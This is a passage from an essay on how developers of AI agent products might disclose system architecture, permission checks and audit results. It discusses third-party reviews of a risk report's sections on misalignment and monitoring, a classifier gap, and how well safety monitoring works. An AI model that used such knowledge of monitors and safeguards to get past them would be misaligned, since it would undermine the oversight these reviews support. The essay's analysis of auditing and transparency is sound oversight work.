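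OpenAI learned of these flaws by showing two outsiders information it withheld from the public. With ordinary software, researchers usually report a flaw to the company privately and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. This practice would suit the numbered hazards on the card that Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose. It works less well for flaws in a learned safeguard that the developer can't fully repair, because the waiting period might never end.

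### Systems that change between cards

Developers change their systems often, so outsiders have trouble keeping their descriptions current. Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three of their April observations by July. A developer knows about its own planned changes, but faults are harder to document because the person writing the disclosure doesn't know about them either.

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic described three such faults, none of them in the weights. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to the way Anthropic balanced traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally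 put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the decline users were complaining about, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A more serious case came to light in August 2026. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web covered the same risk report under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If Anthropic had published a page during those months stating that the filters covered all such conversations, the page would have been wrong even though its author believed it.

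One remedy is to have software write the page, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose for their card. Each time Deskhand's developer releases a version, a program could read the settings and list the model, the tools, the order of the checks, the defaults and how long each store keeps its contents. It could then compare the list with the previous one. For version 4.2, it would have produced something like "payments over £250: final decision moved from reviewing model to owner", and a person would have added the reason. This is becoming easier. Barbaste and colleagues found that developers are moving rules about agents' behaviour from written prompts into configuration files, which a program can read reliably.

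A generated page would have shown the change that made Deskhand's £900 payments riskier. It would not have shown the misrouted requests or the classifier gap if the settings described what Anthropic intended. To find those problems, a developer has to measure what the system does, for instance by comparing the number of conversations the filter screened each day with the total. This comparison could have revealed an eleven-month gap in its first week.

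Generating pages automatically can also mean that people think less about ethics. Prompting writers to do so is one of the four ways Winecoff and Bogen think documentation can improve governance, and they treat the degree of automation as a trade-off. When a program fills in a form, nobody has to consider whether an agent should be able to edit supplier records and then rely on them to skip approval. It makes sense to generate the facts and have a person write the reasons, though the person may start approving the program's text without reading it, as people do with permission requests.

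Test results also need an expiry rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends that every finding include the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, Deskhand's result of 400 blocked payments out of 400 would lapse if the developer rewrote the part of the harness that enforces the limit, but not if the developer changed the layout of the approval screen.

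### Who writes the page and who reads it

Writing and updating a page like Deskhand's probably takes little time. If the developer releases a version every week, one release in five changes something on the page, and each revision takes half a day, the work comes to about five days a year. These figures are invented, and a large company with dozens of products would have more to do. Winecoff and Bogen found that documentation often fails for ordinary reasons, such as fitting badly into people's daily work. They advise teams to write down decisions as they make them, because some are very difficult to reconstruct later. Only eight of the 37 frameworks they reviewed came with any evidence about putting them into practice, so nobody should be confident that a new format will work just because it is sensible.

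Disclosures may also go unread. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, published draft recommendations to help companies decide what to include about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains the thinking behind them. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope has it as a client, so they are advocates for the draft. They base their argument on long experience of corporate reporting, not on a study of readers.

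Allison-Hope and Wallace mainly argue that a report should help a particular reader make a particular decision. Investors decide where to put money, governments what to regulate, and researchers what to study. Some of these readers care about the model, some about the whole system and some about the company. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision.

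That test works well on the Deskhand page. The rule that the owner's approval is final is material to a studio because it might change whether the studio buys the product or how carefully the owner reads each request. The brand of database isn't material. An investor would want different information, such as who on the board is responsible for risk. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on a regular, predictable schedule. That suits facts about the board, but a studio needs to know about a change in the order of permission checks on the day it happens.

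A page of architectural disclosure can be useful even if most customers ignore it. Very few Claude Code users will read its source code, but one developer read enough to find that it detects swearing, and the news reached a general audience within days. Insurers, journalists and consultants could likewise read architectural disclosures and pass on what they find, if enough companies published them in a comparable form.

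Responsibility is harder to sort out than cost. The company behind Deskhand may rent its model from one supplier and run it in a harness from another. Some products already stack harnesses. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenHands can hand work to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, and a program called Omnigent coordinates eleven other companies' harnesses. An action in such a product may have to pass two sets of permission rules, and perhaps neither company knows both.

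This could make even an honest page wrong. The first design fact on Deskhand's page is that one language model proposes every action. If the model's supplier passed certain requests to an older model, as Anthropic does when it blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, Deskhand's developer might not know.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, offers a vocabulary for such cases. The proposal attaches a record to each action that shows who authorised it, which system carried it out and what kind of approval applied. It sorts approvals by whether they could have stopped anything:

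- The record-keeping system, or a control attached to it, could pause the action before it took effect.
- A separate control made the decision, and the system recorded it.
- The agent's own software carried out the action without a firm check beforehand.
- The system learned about the action only afterwards.

The distinction is useful because "approved" can otherwise refer to any of the four. Wang tested the idea on only 96 recorded runs, built from 24 starting cases, in a product that uses it, so it's not yet clear how well it would work elsewhere.

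It seems fairest to make the company whose name is on the product responsible for the whole page, since the studio can complain to that company. For each part it doesn't control, the company could name the supplier and state whether it has checked the supplier's description. It might have to write, "Our model supplier may pass some requests to another model, and we don't know when." Publishing that would be uncomfortable, but it would be useful to readers and would give the company a reason to ask its supplier for a better answer.

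### Checking the description

Readers can't usually tell whether a published description matches the running system. The usual answer is *tiered access*, in which the public gets a summary, customers get their own settings and logs, auditors can examine code and run tests, and regulators can demand the full record. This also eases the problems of secrecy and security, because people who have signed a confidentiality agreement can still see details that would help an attacker.

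Brundage and colleagues describe how auditing could work at frontier AI companies. They think transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor would therefore see private information, such as a model's internals, training records and the minutes of safety decisions, and publish a summary or a redacted report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report.

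They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far to trust an audit:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI in general |
| 2 | More private information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a wider view of the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
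| 3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

So even the best audits today depend heavily on the company's honesty. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies commissioned them. That doesn't make the levels less useful, and they admit that the top two aren't feasible, which does little to promote their own work.

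METR's work shows what outsiders gain from private access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

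Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version has an appendix on monitoring, with sections on automated review, sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and limitations, but a reader could have studied all of it and still been too optimistic about the monitoring.

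Describing a system's architecture can reassure people more than it should if the developer leaves out known failures. The developer may have good security reasons for leaving them out, but it could still state that it knows of failures it hasn't described and let an outsider confirm whether they change the overall picture. Anthropic had one incident removed from the report. It also published a review of the report in which its model Claude argued that a less specific account could have been included and that "the public record is poorer for its absence", as The Next Web reported. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

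The October review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report. In a much deeper assessment that followed, METR staff used internal data and interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

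Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's main report. The redactions covered the analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could publish its conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

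| Assessment | What the outsiders saw | The company's power over publication | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither | There were none |
| METR, November | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact private information, and did | That they happened, and whether they mattered to the conclusions |
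| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, October | Internal code, documents and some staff | Could redact sensitive information | The evaluators couldn't disclose them |

Jurkovic and colleagues had the least access and published their review without redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. Reviewers who see more confidential information probably have to leave more out of what they publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report from its reviewers, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

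A statement about redactions takes almost no effort to write and helps a good deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, opens by stating that no further redactions mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) likewise discussed the passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. A developer could have an outsider write such a statement about its architectural disclosure. The studio's owner would then know whether the missing parts could change who makes the final decision on a payment, without learning what those parts were.

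All this depends on trusting the outside evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, but companies do give it free use of their models.

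Gyges is right about authority, but the October review is some evidence against the stronger charge, because METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and monitoring while Anthropic could still veto the text. It is unknown whether Anthropic would be as tolerant of a finding that threatened a product launch. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies.

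None of this was designed for a firm that makes invoicing software, and a small developer couldn't afford eleven weeks of embedded researchers. But a page like Deskhand's makes fewer claims, and a competent reviewer could check most of them against the code and a test account in much less time. The owner can check some without help, for example by using one payment request for £2,001 to see whether the limit works that day. Only someone with access to the supplier's servers can tell whether a deleted note is gone.
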